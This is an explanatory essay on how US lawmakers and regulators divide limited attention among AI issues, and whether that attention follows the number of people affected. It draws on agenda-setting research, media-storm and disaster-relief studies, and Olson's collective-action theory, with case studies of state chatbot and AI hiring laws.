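# How lawmakers and regulators divide limited attention among AI issues, and whether it follows the number of people affected

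## Limited attention, people affected and harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) presents governments with many separate problems. Chatbots hold intimate conversations with teenagers, software screens job applicants, image generators produce fake nude pictures of real people, and some researchers fear that the most capable systems could help an attacker build a weapon. A legislature or agency can deal with only a few of these problems in a year. *Regulatory attention* means the time, staff and formal action (hearings, bills, laws, rules, investigations) that a government spends on an issue. Political scientists call the process that directs this attention to some problems rather than others *agenda setting*. Whether the problems that affect the most people come first is a question of fact, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as attention and whom one counts as affected.

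### Why attention is scarce

Governments usually have more information about problems than they can sort and act on. In *The Politics of Attention*, a study of how the US government sets its priorities, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe policymakers constantly receiving facts from agencies, interest groups, academics and journalists. Much of this information is unsolicited, because a group that stays quiet lets its competitors make their case unopposed. Jones and Baumgartner write in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that leaders handle many topics but attend to them one at a time. Committees and offices can work on different subjects in parallel, up to a point. A decision then requires what Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls the "serial shift", in which the institution turns from several issues to a single one while the others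 wait.

Bills can wait a long time even when nobody opposes the one ahead of them. *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020) describes a bill against human trafficking that reached the US Senate floor in March 2015. Only then did Democrats discover that it contained a limit on abortion funding, which no witness at the committee hearing had discussed. The Senate eventually passed the bill by 99 votes to 0, but the dispute held up other measures and delayed the vote on a new attorney general.

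Congress has little floor time to divide among issues. In 2025 the House of Representatives sat for 169 days and 582 hours, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), and its members introduced 8,101 measures. If the House had divided those hours equally, each measure would have had a little over four minutes. The Senate sat for 1,265 hours and its members introduced about half as many measures, though senators also spend floor time on nominations.

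Committees exist to do the sifting beforehand, and they have fewer staff to do it than they once had. House committees employed 1,891 staff in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 38%, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), a report written for Congress's own research service. The figures are approximate because Petersen counted names in telephone directories. Most of the drop came between 1994 and 1995. The number of staff in members' personal offices, who spend much of their time on constituents, held roughly steady. Senate committee staff grew slightly, from 1,084 in 1977 to 1,194 in 2022, according to Jim Saksa of the newspaper Roll Call.

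Fewer staff and less time are likely to affect hearings, the public sessions at which committees question witnesses. Lewallen and colleagues coded 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all that Congress held. The average number of witnesses per hearing fell in sixteen of nineteen policy areas. Science and technology, the area nearest to AI, was one of the exceptions. But the share of its hearings that examined a proposed solution, rather than airing a problem or reviewing an existing programme, fell by about four percentage points with each two-year Congress, the steepest decline of any area. Lewallen and colleagues concede that this may not be a failing, since Congress may want to learn about new problems. The data also end well before the current wave of AI bills.

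Committees also can't divide attention exactly in proportion to problems, because hearings come in whole units. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* (2025) reports that the House education committee held 13 full-committee hearings in 2023 and 2024, down from 45 in 2007 and 2008. The budget committee held 17 in 2023 and 2024. When a committee holds 13 hearings, each is nearly 8% of the total, so an issue that merited 2% of the education committee's attention would be due about a quarter of a hearing. The committee could give it a full hearing about every eight years, include it in a hearing on a broader topic, or skip it. Subcommittee hearings, which the Congressional Research Service leaves out of its count, make the units smaller but don't remove the problem. Some mismatch between problems and attention would therefore appear even in a legislature that tried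 hard to be proportional, so a mismatch is not by itself evidence of bias.

State legislatures, which also write AI law, mostly have less time and far less help. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas had no regular session in 2026, and New Mexico's ran from January 20 to February 19, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *2026 Legislative Session Calendar*. Alabama allows its lawmakers 30 legislative days within 105 calendar days, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*. Illinois's legislature meets throughout the year, yet the Illinois House of Representatives' *Legislative Days for Calendar Year 2026* listed 46 session days, all before June.

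Many state lawmakers also have another job. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) puts ten states in its full-time group and fourteen in its part-time group, where legislative work takes up a little over half of a full-time job. State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures* (2022) found 4.4 staff per state legislator, compared with 36.7 per member of Congress. Part-time legislatures had only 1.7 staff per legislator, yet they passed the largest share of their bills in 2021, 34% compared with 12% in full-time legislatures. So a lack of time and staff probably has less effect on how much a legislature passes than on how much of that legislation anyone examines closely.

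### How to measure attention

Researchers cannot observe a government's attention directly, so they count records of what it does. *Comparative Studies of Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, 2011) introduces a project that uses one coding scheme to count laws, bills, parliamentary questions and prime ministers' speeches in eleven countries. Some of these take far more effort to produce than others, and those that take little effort are weaker evidence that a government has given something up for the issue.

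News coverage uses none of a government's resources. It measures *salience*, meaning how prominent an issue is in the news, in public opinion or among politicians at a given time. Salience can jump without any change in the underlying problem. US policymakers had plenty of information about trouble at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters published photographs of the abuse. Jones and Baumgartner use the case to show how vividness alone can move an issue up the agenda. Counts of news stories also leave out what officials do without publicity.

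Introducing a bill takes only one willing legislator and some drafting time. Counts of bills introduced therefore show early, and in fine detail, which subjects politicians want their names on, but they are a poor guide to whether other legislators care about those subjects. The counts can also combine bills with measures that cannot become law. Of the 6,128 measures that the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists as introduced between January and August 2026, 806 were simple resolutions, which state one chamber's opinion or settle its internal business.

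A hearing takes up a day of the whole committee's time, along with staff time and members' patience, and it displaces another subject. But one hearing may be worth far more than another. Lewallen and colleagues classify hearings by purpose (examining a problem, the running of an existing policy, or a proposed solution) and by stance. A "positional" hearing presents only one side's case, while an "exploratory" one presents several. In their data, 44% of hearings dealt with a proposed solution, and roughly three in ten heard only one side. A simple count of hearings treats an inquiry with seventeen witnesses the same as one held for show with three, and it doesn't record what happened afterwards.

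Laws take much more effort. Where a constitution separates powers, reaching a deal generally takes more work than holding the hearings and passing the text afterward, according to Jones and Baumgartner. Congress enacted only 34 public laws in the first eight months of 2026, while its members introduced 5,069 new bills. (Dividing the first number by the second does not give the *enactment rate*, the share of introduced bills that become law, because bills from 2025 were still alive and bills from 2026 could still pass.) A law is good evidence of attention, but a count of laws understates the number of subjects Congress has dealt with, because Congress often bundles many bills into one long statute. Counting pages is no better. The Fulcrum, a news site about US politics, notes that President Trump had signed 1,976 pages of legislation by late 2025, and that just two of them made the cuts to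 foreign aid, which had enormous consequences. A count of laws can also be zero for an issue the government is busy with, because older law may already cover it.

Budgets record what a government keeps paying for year after year. They measure attention to defence or health care better than attention to AI rules, because a legal duty on companies may cost the treasury almost nothing, and spending on a new subject usually starts within an older budget line. Enforcement, which includes investigations, orders and fines, occupies lawyers and technical staff for months on a single company. It is the best sign that a rule has force, but it covers only what an agency has the legal power and staff to pursue, and it misses firms that complied without resisting. These last measures are only loosely ordered, since a large budget programme can take more resources than any investigation, and a small fine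 takes fewer than a statute.

How responsive a government appears to be to the public can depend on whether researchers count its speeches or its laws. In *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, Bevan and Jennings compared the problems that people in the United States and Britain named as most important between 1951 and 2003 with what their governments did. Executive speeches followed the public's priorities more closely than laws and budgets did. They attributed the difference to *institutional friction*, the effort it takes to act within an institution.

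### Exposure, harm and severity

"People affected" is just as slippery as "attention". The phrase can mean *people exposed*, everyone who uses an AI system or is subject to it. A job applicant whom a program screens out is exposed without ever having touched the program. It can also mean *people harmed*, the part of those exposed who suffer a loss because of it. Neither figure includes *severity*, how bad the loss is for each person harmed. *Expected harm* puts the pieces together:

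expected harm = people exposed × chance that each is harmed × severity

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Issue A is a shopping chatbot that sometimes quotes the wrong price. It has 50 million users, and each year 2% of them lose money, typically $20. Issue B is a hospital program that sometimes recommends sending a seriously ill patient home. It assesses 20,000 patients a year, and 1% of them suffer lasting harm, valued in this example at $500,000 per patient. Suppose a committee has 13 hearings to divide between the two issues in proportion to whichever measure it chooses.

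| Measure | Issue A | Issue B | Hearings for A | Hearings for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 50,000,000 | 20,000 | 13 | 0 |
| People harmed in a year | 1,000,000 | 200 | 13 | 0 |
| Severity, per person harmed | $20 | $500,000 | 0 | 13 |
| Expected harm in a year | $20 million | $100 million | 2 | 11 |

The facts are the same in every row. Issue A is 2,500 times larger than issue B when measured by exposure, and B never gets a hearing. When the measure is expected harm, B is five times larger than A and gets nearly all the hearings.

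Expected harm leaves out the least of any measure in the table, but it is also the least certain. If 10% of the chatbot's users lost money instead of 2%, the two issues would tie. They would also tie if the hospital program harmed 40 patients a year instead of 200, and an estimate based on a handful of reported cases could easily be wrong by that much. The $500,000 is a judgement about what a ruined life is worth in money, and someone who put it at $100,000 would also get a tie. Exposure is often available from a company's user figures or a survey, so I expect public argument to lean towards it whether or not it is what matters.

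### What attention follows and what it should follow

Researchers can use bill records and hearing counts to test whether attention follows the number of people affected. Judging whether governments have their priorities wrong also requires a view about what governments owe to whom, which counts cannot provide. In the example above, a legislature that gave 11 of its 13 hearings to the hospital program would be ignoring the number of people affected almost entirely, and many people would think it had done its job well.

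Legislatures have responsibilities besides reducing harm. Lewallen and colleagues say Congress has two, making policy and representing the public, and the second includes paying attention to the issues the public thinks important. If voters worry most about a rare harm, a legislature that takes it up first may be representing them faithfully while neglecting larger harms.

Some people think events and news coverage set the agenda, while others think organised interests and the ease of passing a bill determine what gets through. People also disagree about how governments should divide their attention. Some argue that it should follow expected harm. Others argue that the number of people affected is the wrong guide, because a government can have more reason to address a grave wrong to a few people than a small loss to many.

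## The view that events and news coverage set the agenda

A problem can hurt many people for years without getting a hearing, then get several in a month because of a vivid event. People who think events and news set the agenda consider this pattern normal. They think the number of people affected matters mainly because a widespread problem is more likely to produce a shocking case. Political scientists have tested versions of this idea on decades of American budgets, hearings and disaster relief, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

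### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic problems rises and falls in much the same way, whatever is happening to the problem. He called this the *issue-attention cycle* and divided it into five stages. In the first stage, the problem exists and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event or series of events alarms the wider public, and people feel confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of people, as smog comes from cars. In the fourth, interest declines because people get discouraged, feel threatened or become bored, and usually also because another problem has just reached its second stage. In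 the last stage, the problem gets only occasional bursts of interest, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up when alarm was highest generally continue.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it had three features. First, the sufferers are a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, though that can still mean millions of people. Everyone else suffers too little to keep thinking about the problem. Second, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from whatever causes the suffering. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. On this account, a problem that hurts most of the population may hold attention for as long as it lasts. But among problems that hurt only a minority, Downs gives no reason to think that one with ten million sufferers will hold attention longer than one with one million.

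Downs relied on observation rather than counts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in 2,071 organisational changes in the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, such as the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. Activity peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

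But activity didn't fall back to its earlier level. In five areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, it averaged 66% higher after the peak than before. That figure somewhat overstates the increase, because the last "decade" in the data covers twelve and a half years and the first covers less than seven. Transportation, one of the five, had 22 changes in the last period and 20 in the 1950s, so its yearly rate fell. The increases in defence and welfare are too large to be explained by the unequal periods. A short burst of public interest can evidently leave behind organisations that keep working on a subject long after most people have stopped thinking about it.

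Downs said little about which events set off the alarm. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used the term *focusing event* for a crisis or disaster that moves a problem onto the political agenda. Kingdon thought a law also needs a proposal that specialists have already worked out and a political mood that favours it, and that the chance to bring these together, which he called a policy window, soon closes. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills, later narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that harm, or could harm, a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Many harms from AI could never produce an event of this kind. A hiring program that wrongly rejects applicants does so one at a time, and most of them never find out why.

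### Why weak signals get no answer and strong ones get too much

Jones and Baumgartner explain the bursts without assuming that the public is fickle. Their model starts with an ideal official who wants to respond in proportion to each problem. The official would collect many indicators of the problem, weight each by its reliability and relevance, add them up, and adjust policy by the total. Sums of many separate influences tend to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, even when the individual influences do not. Policy changes would therefore follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones.

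Real officials, short of time, tend to fix on one indicator and neglect the others until something forces them to catch up. Policy then stays almost still for long periods and occasionally jumps. Statisticians can measure this pattern with *kurtosis*:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − mean)²]²

Here x is the size of each change. The fourth power gives much more weight to changes far from the average, so kurtosis is high when a record consists mostly of tiny changes, with a few huge ones and few medium-sized ones. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Jones and Baumgartner simulated an official who used five artificial indicators. The kurtosis of the official's decisions was 2.94 when the indicators had equal weights and 5.65 when one indicator had 80% of the weight.

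Institutional friction then adds costs of its own. Let S be the strength of the signal that something is wrong, b the benefit from reacting to it, C the cost of acting and R the response. Jones and Baumgartner compare three cases:

- With no costs, R = bS, and the response is always proportional to the signal.
- With a fixed cost, R = bS − C. The government ignores every signal too weak to cover the cost, and above that threshold it responds in proportion.
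- With a cost that depends on the signal, R = bS × C. Weak signals get almost no response, and strong ones get more than their strength would justify.

They think the third case is nearest to politics. People who would rather do nothing can usually block action when a signal is weak, but when it is strong, some of them join in and push for more than the original problem required. The second case differs because a threshold alone does not produce an over-reaction.

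To see what such obstacles do, Jones and Baumgartner drew 10,000 random signals from a normal distribution. They cubed each one to represent the limits of human attention, then cubed the results to represent institutions. Cubing shrinks small numbers and enlarges large ones, so a signal of 0.5 becomes 0.125 and then 0.002, while a signal of 2 becomes 8 and then 512. The signals' kurtosis rose from about 3 to 36 after the first step and 977 after the second.

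They concede that the choice of a cube is arbitrary. The last figure, 977, deserves little weight because it depends on a handful of extreme draws. The exact kurtosis of a normal variable cubed twice is about 187,000, which a sample of 10,000 is too small to show. A second simulation is closer to how governments work. In it, the government responds only partly to signals below a threshold, and whatever it leaves unanswered adds to the pressure in the next period unless a signal in the opposite direction cancels it. Over a million periods, with a high threshold and a 40% response to anything below it, kurtosis was about 371, compared with 3 without friction.

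Jones and Baumgartner then used real data to calculate how much the share of news stories, hearings and laws going to each of 19 policy areas had changed each year since the late 1940s. They did much the same for some sixty categories of federal spending. They also measured how quickly large increases become rarer as they get larger. A low number on this measure means that big jumps are relatively common.

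| Record | Kurtosis | Rate at which large increases become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.89 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.65 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.58 |
| Laws enacted | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| Budget authority | 85.3 | not comparable (a more extreme type of curve) |

The kurtosis ranking is roughly what friction would produce, with news near the bottom and budgets far above everything else. But laws rank below hearings, although they take much more effort, and presidents' executive orders, at 9.8, rank below newspaper stories. Jones and Baumgartner admit that some records are out of order and that kurtosis is a finicky statistic. On the second measure, news, hearings and laws fall into the expected order.

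The US government does change course in bursts, and the bursts are generally larger where acting takes more effort. These figures don't show what the government is responding to. Jones and Baumgartner did not measure the signals that reached the government. They inferred from the mathematics of sums that the signals must have followed a bell curve. Later researchers tried to measure the signals directly. A government that ignored the news and rewrote its laws only after wars would also show high kurtosis.

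### Attention compared with the size of the problem

Jones and Baumgartner could check attention against official statistics for three problems. If attention followed harm, congressional hearings on the economy should have risen and fallen with unemployment, hearings on crime with the violent crime rate, and hearings on poverty with the share of families below the poverty line. They also had Gallup polling data on how many people named each subject as the most important problem facing the country.

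Hearings on the economy came closest to following the number of people affected. Public concern and the ideology of members of Congress accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the number of hearings. Jones and Baumgartner found that the unemployment rate made no detectable difference once they allowed for public concern, but unemployment did raise concern, which in turn raised the number of hearings. On the economy, Congress seems to respond to large numbers of affected people, provided that those people are worried and say so.

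Hearings on crime followed the violent crime rate fairly closely until about 1990. In the late 1960s, when riots broke out in many American cities, news coverage, public concern, hearings and spending all rose together, much as Downs would have expected. Coverage and concern dropped after the mid-1970s, but hearings kept rising with the crime rate. Spending kept rising through the 1990s even as crime fell, probably because agencies and professional groups that wanted more spending existed by then.

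Congress became interested in welfare in the 1960s, while the poverty rate was already dropping quickly. When poverty rose between 1978 and 1982, neither hearings nor budgets increased. Over the whole period, Congress held fewer hearings on welfare when more families were poor, and the number of hearings depended mostly on how liberal its members were.

Jones and Baumgartner think the likely reason for these differences is how many voters feel threatened. In 1982 nearly three-quarters of the answers to Gallup's question named the economy. Crime never got above 27%, and poverty peaked at 12%. These data cover only three issues in one country, and lawmakers may have passed over a hearing on poverty because they were dealing with a war, not because they were indifferent. Even so, the poverty record is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that attention follows harm. The evidence doesn't clearly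 support the events view either. In the crime data, the number of *New York Times* stories about crime had no detectable effect on the number of hearings, contrary to what people who think the press sets the agenda would expect.

### News coverage and congressional hearings

A larger study, which covered all domestic topics and used monthly rather than yearly counts, did find an effect. In *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006. They sorted both into 16 topics and calculated each topic's monthly share of the front page and of the hearings. When a topic's share of the front page rose by one percentage point over three months, its share of hearings in the following month was 0.44 points higher on average.

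They also tested whether a story counts for more when many similar stories appear around the same time. Earlier work had defined a *media storm* as a period of a week or more in which coverage of a subject grows to at least two and a half times the previous week's level and takes up at least a fifth of the front page. The *Times* had 61 domestic storms in those eleven years, on subjects that included the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina. Without a recent storm, an extra percentage point of coverage was associated with an extra 0.26 of a point in hearings. The figure was 0.39 if the topic had a storm in one of the previous three months, and 0.53 if it had storms in two of them.

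Walgrave and colleagues give the example of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose family fought in court over the removal of her feeding tube. The case directly affected a single family, and the researchers doubt that Congress would have held any hearings on it without the storm of news coverage.

These results support the idea that news moves hearings, but the evidence for a threshold is weaker than it first appears. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed months with and without storms separately, the effect of coverage was 0.68 with a storm and 0.20 without. That difference is large but only marginally significant, because there were so few storms. Their main equation also subtracts 2.4 points of hearings for each month with a storm, which the steeper effect of coverage must then offset. By these estimates, a topic with a storm gets more hearings than an equally covered topic without one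 only if it has averaged more than about 18% of the front page for three months. The average topic had about 3%. The whole equation explains only about 5% of the variation in hearings within a topic, so other factors account for most of it.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Hearings generate news, although Walgrave and colleagues found a stronger effect in the other direction, from news to hearings. They explicitly do not claim that the press has an independent effect, since heavy coverage of a hurricane usually reflects an actual hurricane. The result for crime may not contradict theirs, because news could bring a hearing forward by a few months without changing how many Congress holds in a year, and annual data would miss that.

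### Disaster relief and the Olympic Games

Something that changes the news without changing the problem would settle the question. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses the Olympic Games and other big news stories for this purpose. It examines which of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 received US government relief. In an average year, these disasters killed around 63,000 people and affected 125 million. Some happened during the Olympics or on days when other big stories filled the news. Earthquake victims need just as much help during the Olympics, so if they get less, the likely reason is that the Games have pushed the earthquake out of the news.

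Disasters were less likely to receive relief when they competed with other major news. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster that struck when competing news was heaviest needed six times as many casualties as one that struck when it was lightest.

Reporters also covered some kinds of disaster far more than others. According to Eisensee and Strömberg, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. As a result, more relief went to victims of volcanoes and earthquakes, which are sudden and easy to film, and less to victims of epidemics, droughts and cold spells, which kill people gradually.

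Disasters that killed or affected more people were still more likely to get both coverage and relief, but each death raised those chances much less when the disaster unfolded slowly or happened in a busy news week.

This is the best evidence for the events view, because chance decided which disasters had to compete with the Games for coverage. But it concerns emergency relief, which officials can approve in days, and the victims were mostly foreigners with no vote or representative in the United States. A law takes months or years, which leaves time for the news to change several times and for people with a stake in the outcome to make themselves heard. The week's news is therefore likely to matter less to whether a statute passes than to whether officials approve relief.

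### Whether bursts might be sensible

These bursts do not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. Passing a law takes a minimum of drafting, bargaining and floor time, however small the problem, so a sensible legislature would wait until a growing problem was worth that effort, then deal with it all at once. A legislature that acted on each subject in one year out of ten, at exactly the right moment, would still look erratic by the kurtosis test, because its record would have nine zeros for every large number and a kurtosis of about 8.

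Jones and Baumgartner see some merit in a government that is slow to respond. The framers of the US constitution deliberately made laws difficult to pass, and a government that responded to every new signal could not plan. They also think it reasonable to require a large majority for a major change, since it binds people who voted against it.

The objection shows that high kurtosis is poor evidence of bad judgement. It also refutes a common argument about AI, that years of inaction followed by a sudden law prove that lawmakers respond only to headlines. But it can't explain why some problems cross the threshold before others. If fixed costs were the only factor, the problems where action would do the most good would cross first, and the Olympics would make no difference. Fixed costs also don't explain why Congress became interested in poverty as it declined and lost interest as it grew.

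A second test is the size of the response once it comes. A fixed barrier to action can delay a response but can't make it excessive. The defenders of bursts of attention have a stronger case on this test, because the main direct evidence of over-reaction is shaky. That evidence is a finding that each additional news story has a larger effect during media storms.

### The chatbot laws

Of all AI subjects, companion chatbots seem to fit the events view best. A *companion chatbot* is an AI system that people build or use for ongoing personal or emotional conversation. The first death to attract wide notice was in Belgium, where the newspaper *La Libre* reported in March 2023 that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. News outlets around the world covered the story, but no American state passed a law on companion chatbots that year or the next.

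In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The *New York Times* covered the story at length the same week. Two families in Texas sued the company in December. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. New York moved faster than California by putting rules into its state budget, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in May.

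Federal attention increased quickly at the end of that summer. In mid-August Reuters reported that internal guidelines at Meta, the owner of Facebook, had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. On August 26 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about how their chatbots affect children. Five days later Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Padilla's bill on October 13, not quite a year after Garcia's lawsuit. State legislators then introduced far more chatbot bills in 2026 than in 2025.

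The contents of the two laws are better evidence for the events view than their timing is. Both New York and California require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide and to remind users that they are talking to a machine, though California requires repeated reminders only for users the company knows are minors. These requirements address the harms and confusion that the parents described in court. Legislators who had started from the most common complaints about chatbots might instead have written laws about, say, privacy or bad advice.

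The dates fit this view less well. New York's law came months before the Raine lawsuit and the Senate hearing, and Padilla's bill had been in the California legislature since January, so the events of that August and September cannot have prompted either. They may have helped Padilla's bill pass its last few votes, which is closer to Kingdon's account, in which an event helps a proposal that is already waiting. Chatbots also did not need a media storm in the strict sense to get lawmakers' attention. They very probably never took up a fifth of the *Times* front page for a week, and a few lawsuits with named children and parents willing to testify seem to have been enough.

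The number of people using chatbots was also growing quickly in these years, so lawmakers who cared only about how many people were exposed would have become more interested over the same period. The sequence of dates alone can't rule out this explanation. But who appeared at the hearings counts against it, and so does the fact that interest jumped within weeks of particular lawsuits while use climbed steadily.

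In Downs's terms, the subject had reached the second stage by late 2025 and was entering the third, when people discover the drawbacks of acting on a problem. On the day Newsom signed Padilla's bill, he vetoed a stricter one on the grounds that it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, many of whom find them useful. State legislatures had not reached the fourth stage in 2026, but bills lag behind public interest. Most state sessions begin in January, and legislators would have prepared many of the 2026 bills during the alarm of the previous autumn, so the number of bills could keep growing for a while after the public had lost interest.

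The supply of events may matter more. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which means no trial testimony and less news coverage. But other families had filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. If interest does fade, some of the rules it produced will stay in effect, as Downs would have expected. Starting in July 2027, California's law will require chatbot companies to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they handle users in crisis.

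## The view that organised interests and ease of passage decide

Two chatbot bills prompted by the same deaths reached California's Governor Newsom in 2025. He signed Steve Padilla's and vetoed the stricter one, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. News coverage can explain why California took up the subject, but not why only one bill became law, since both had the same coverage. People who think organised interests decide start from cases like this. They argue that events put an issue on the agenda, and then organisation, party and the difficulty of acting determine which bills pass and what they contain.

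Newsom blamed the bill's breadth, but Bauer-Kahan blamed social media companies, which she said had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. The Daily Journal could not verify the exact sum but thought she had a point. The legislature passed the bill anyway, so if the lobbying worked, it influenced the governor. Trade groups also argued that the bill defined AI companions so broadly that it would cover educational tools, and that parts of it were subjective enough to invite a wave of lawsuits, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Those arguments could have persuaded the governor regardless of how much companies spent on lobbyists.

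### Why small groups out-organise large ones

The theory behind this view comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose everyone in a group would gain from a law. Each member gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each does best by letting the others pay for the campaign. Let V be the gain to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of a campaign. A self-interested member will pay for the campaign alone only if

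F × V > C

In a small group, F can be large enough for one member to go ahead. In a very large group it almost never is.

In an invented example, a rule on hiring software would save ten million job applicants $10 each and cost five software companies $8 million each. The applicants' total gain of $100 million would exceed the companies' total loss of $40 million. A campaign for or against the rule costs $2 million. Any one of the companies would pay for a campaign alone to save $8 million. No applicant would spend $2 million to save $10, and a $5 donation would make no noticeable difference. Legislators therefore hear from the companies and from hardly any applicants. With 100 million applicants, the total gain would be $1 billion, but each applicant would still have only $10 at stake and no reason to act. On Olson's account, a harm spread thinly over many people gets little organised attention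 however many people it reaches.

Olson allowed that a large group can still organise if it can compel its members to pay, or if it offers them something that outsiders don't get, as unions and professional associations do. Lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that exists for other reasons. So nurses or actors may have someone to speak for them about AI, while job applicants rejected by an AI system and shoppers charged more by one usually don't.

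The theory also seems to predict that a few people who each lose a great deal will act. Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots, approached lawmakers in her state about a bill, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). But Olson's theory explains her case poorly, because no law could give her back anything that would justify the effort. It also doesn't easily explain why more than 70 consumer, labour and child-safety organisations endorsed *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law published by the Consumer Federation of America. Olson could reply that these groups already existed for other purposes. That is true of many of them, but someone still has to choose to fund them.

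### Party, and the price of a bill

Concentrated interests sometimes support regulation. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how Idaho in 2019 became the first state to pass a law on AI in pretrial risk assessment, software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Such software threatens bail insurers, which lose business when courts release people without bail. The head of their trade association, Jeff Clayton, helped draft and amend the bill. Idaho's criminal defence lawyers opposed it, arguing that bail was already unfair to poor defendants and that bias in algorithms was only a theoretical worry. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. When that requirement ran into trouble, the sponsor kept only a duty to open the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

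Idaho dropped the expensive and divisive part, and much the same happened in Illinois. In 2019 the Illinois legislature required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. The bill left its House committee without debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notices might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software. If Flowers was right, the measures that pass most easily can do little to reduce the harm.

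Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they invited. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but the parties disagreed about what to do. Two-thirds of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans, and support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among those worth listening to.

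A party with enough votes can pass an AI bill over the objections of organised interests. In 2021, Colorado's Democrats passed a bill on insurers' use of AI on party lines, although ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for sweeping exemptions. Twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it. Parinandi and colleagues studied state AI legislation in 2024 and found, in Jacobson and colleagues' summary, that individual legislators' party and ideology mattered more and more, particularly on consumer protection, but that one-party control of the state government did not explain which states adopted AI laws. Unemployment and inflation explained adoption better, which suggests that a legislature's readiness to take up AI depends partly on what else it has to deal with.

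Jacobson and colleagues chose their four cases from laws that passed. This seriously limits how well the cases can test Olson's theory, because lobbyists may have most of their influence over bills that never reach a vote.

### Whether Congress follows the public

If organised interests dominated completely, public interest in AI would have little effect on what politicians talk about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff counted the messages by week and used keywords to identify those about innovation, ethics, or competition with rivals such as China.

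When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages about AI in the same week. Schiff puts this at 22% above their normal number, but their total of 1,477 messages works out at more than nine a week, which would make the increase nearer 16%. Congress's influence on the public was only about 2%. In a second model, which tested whether the public's messages came first, the public also led Congress and not the reverse.

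The effect was 20% for messages about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, and only the first was statistically significant. Schiff concludes that politicians may listen to the public only when it talks about AI's economic side. That would support the organised-interests view, but the evidence is weak. The effect for ethics was about two-thirds the size of the effect for innovation, and with only 413 congressional messages about ethics in three years, the study could easily have missed a real influence. People who tweeted with #AI in 2018 were also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and only 5% of their messages touched on ethics.

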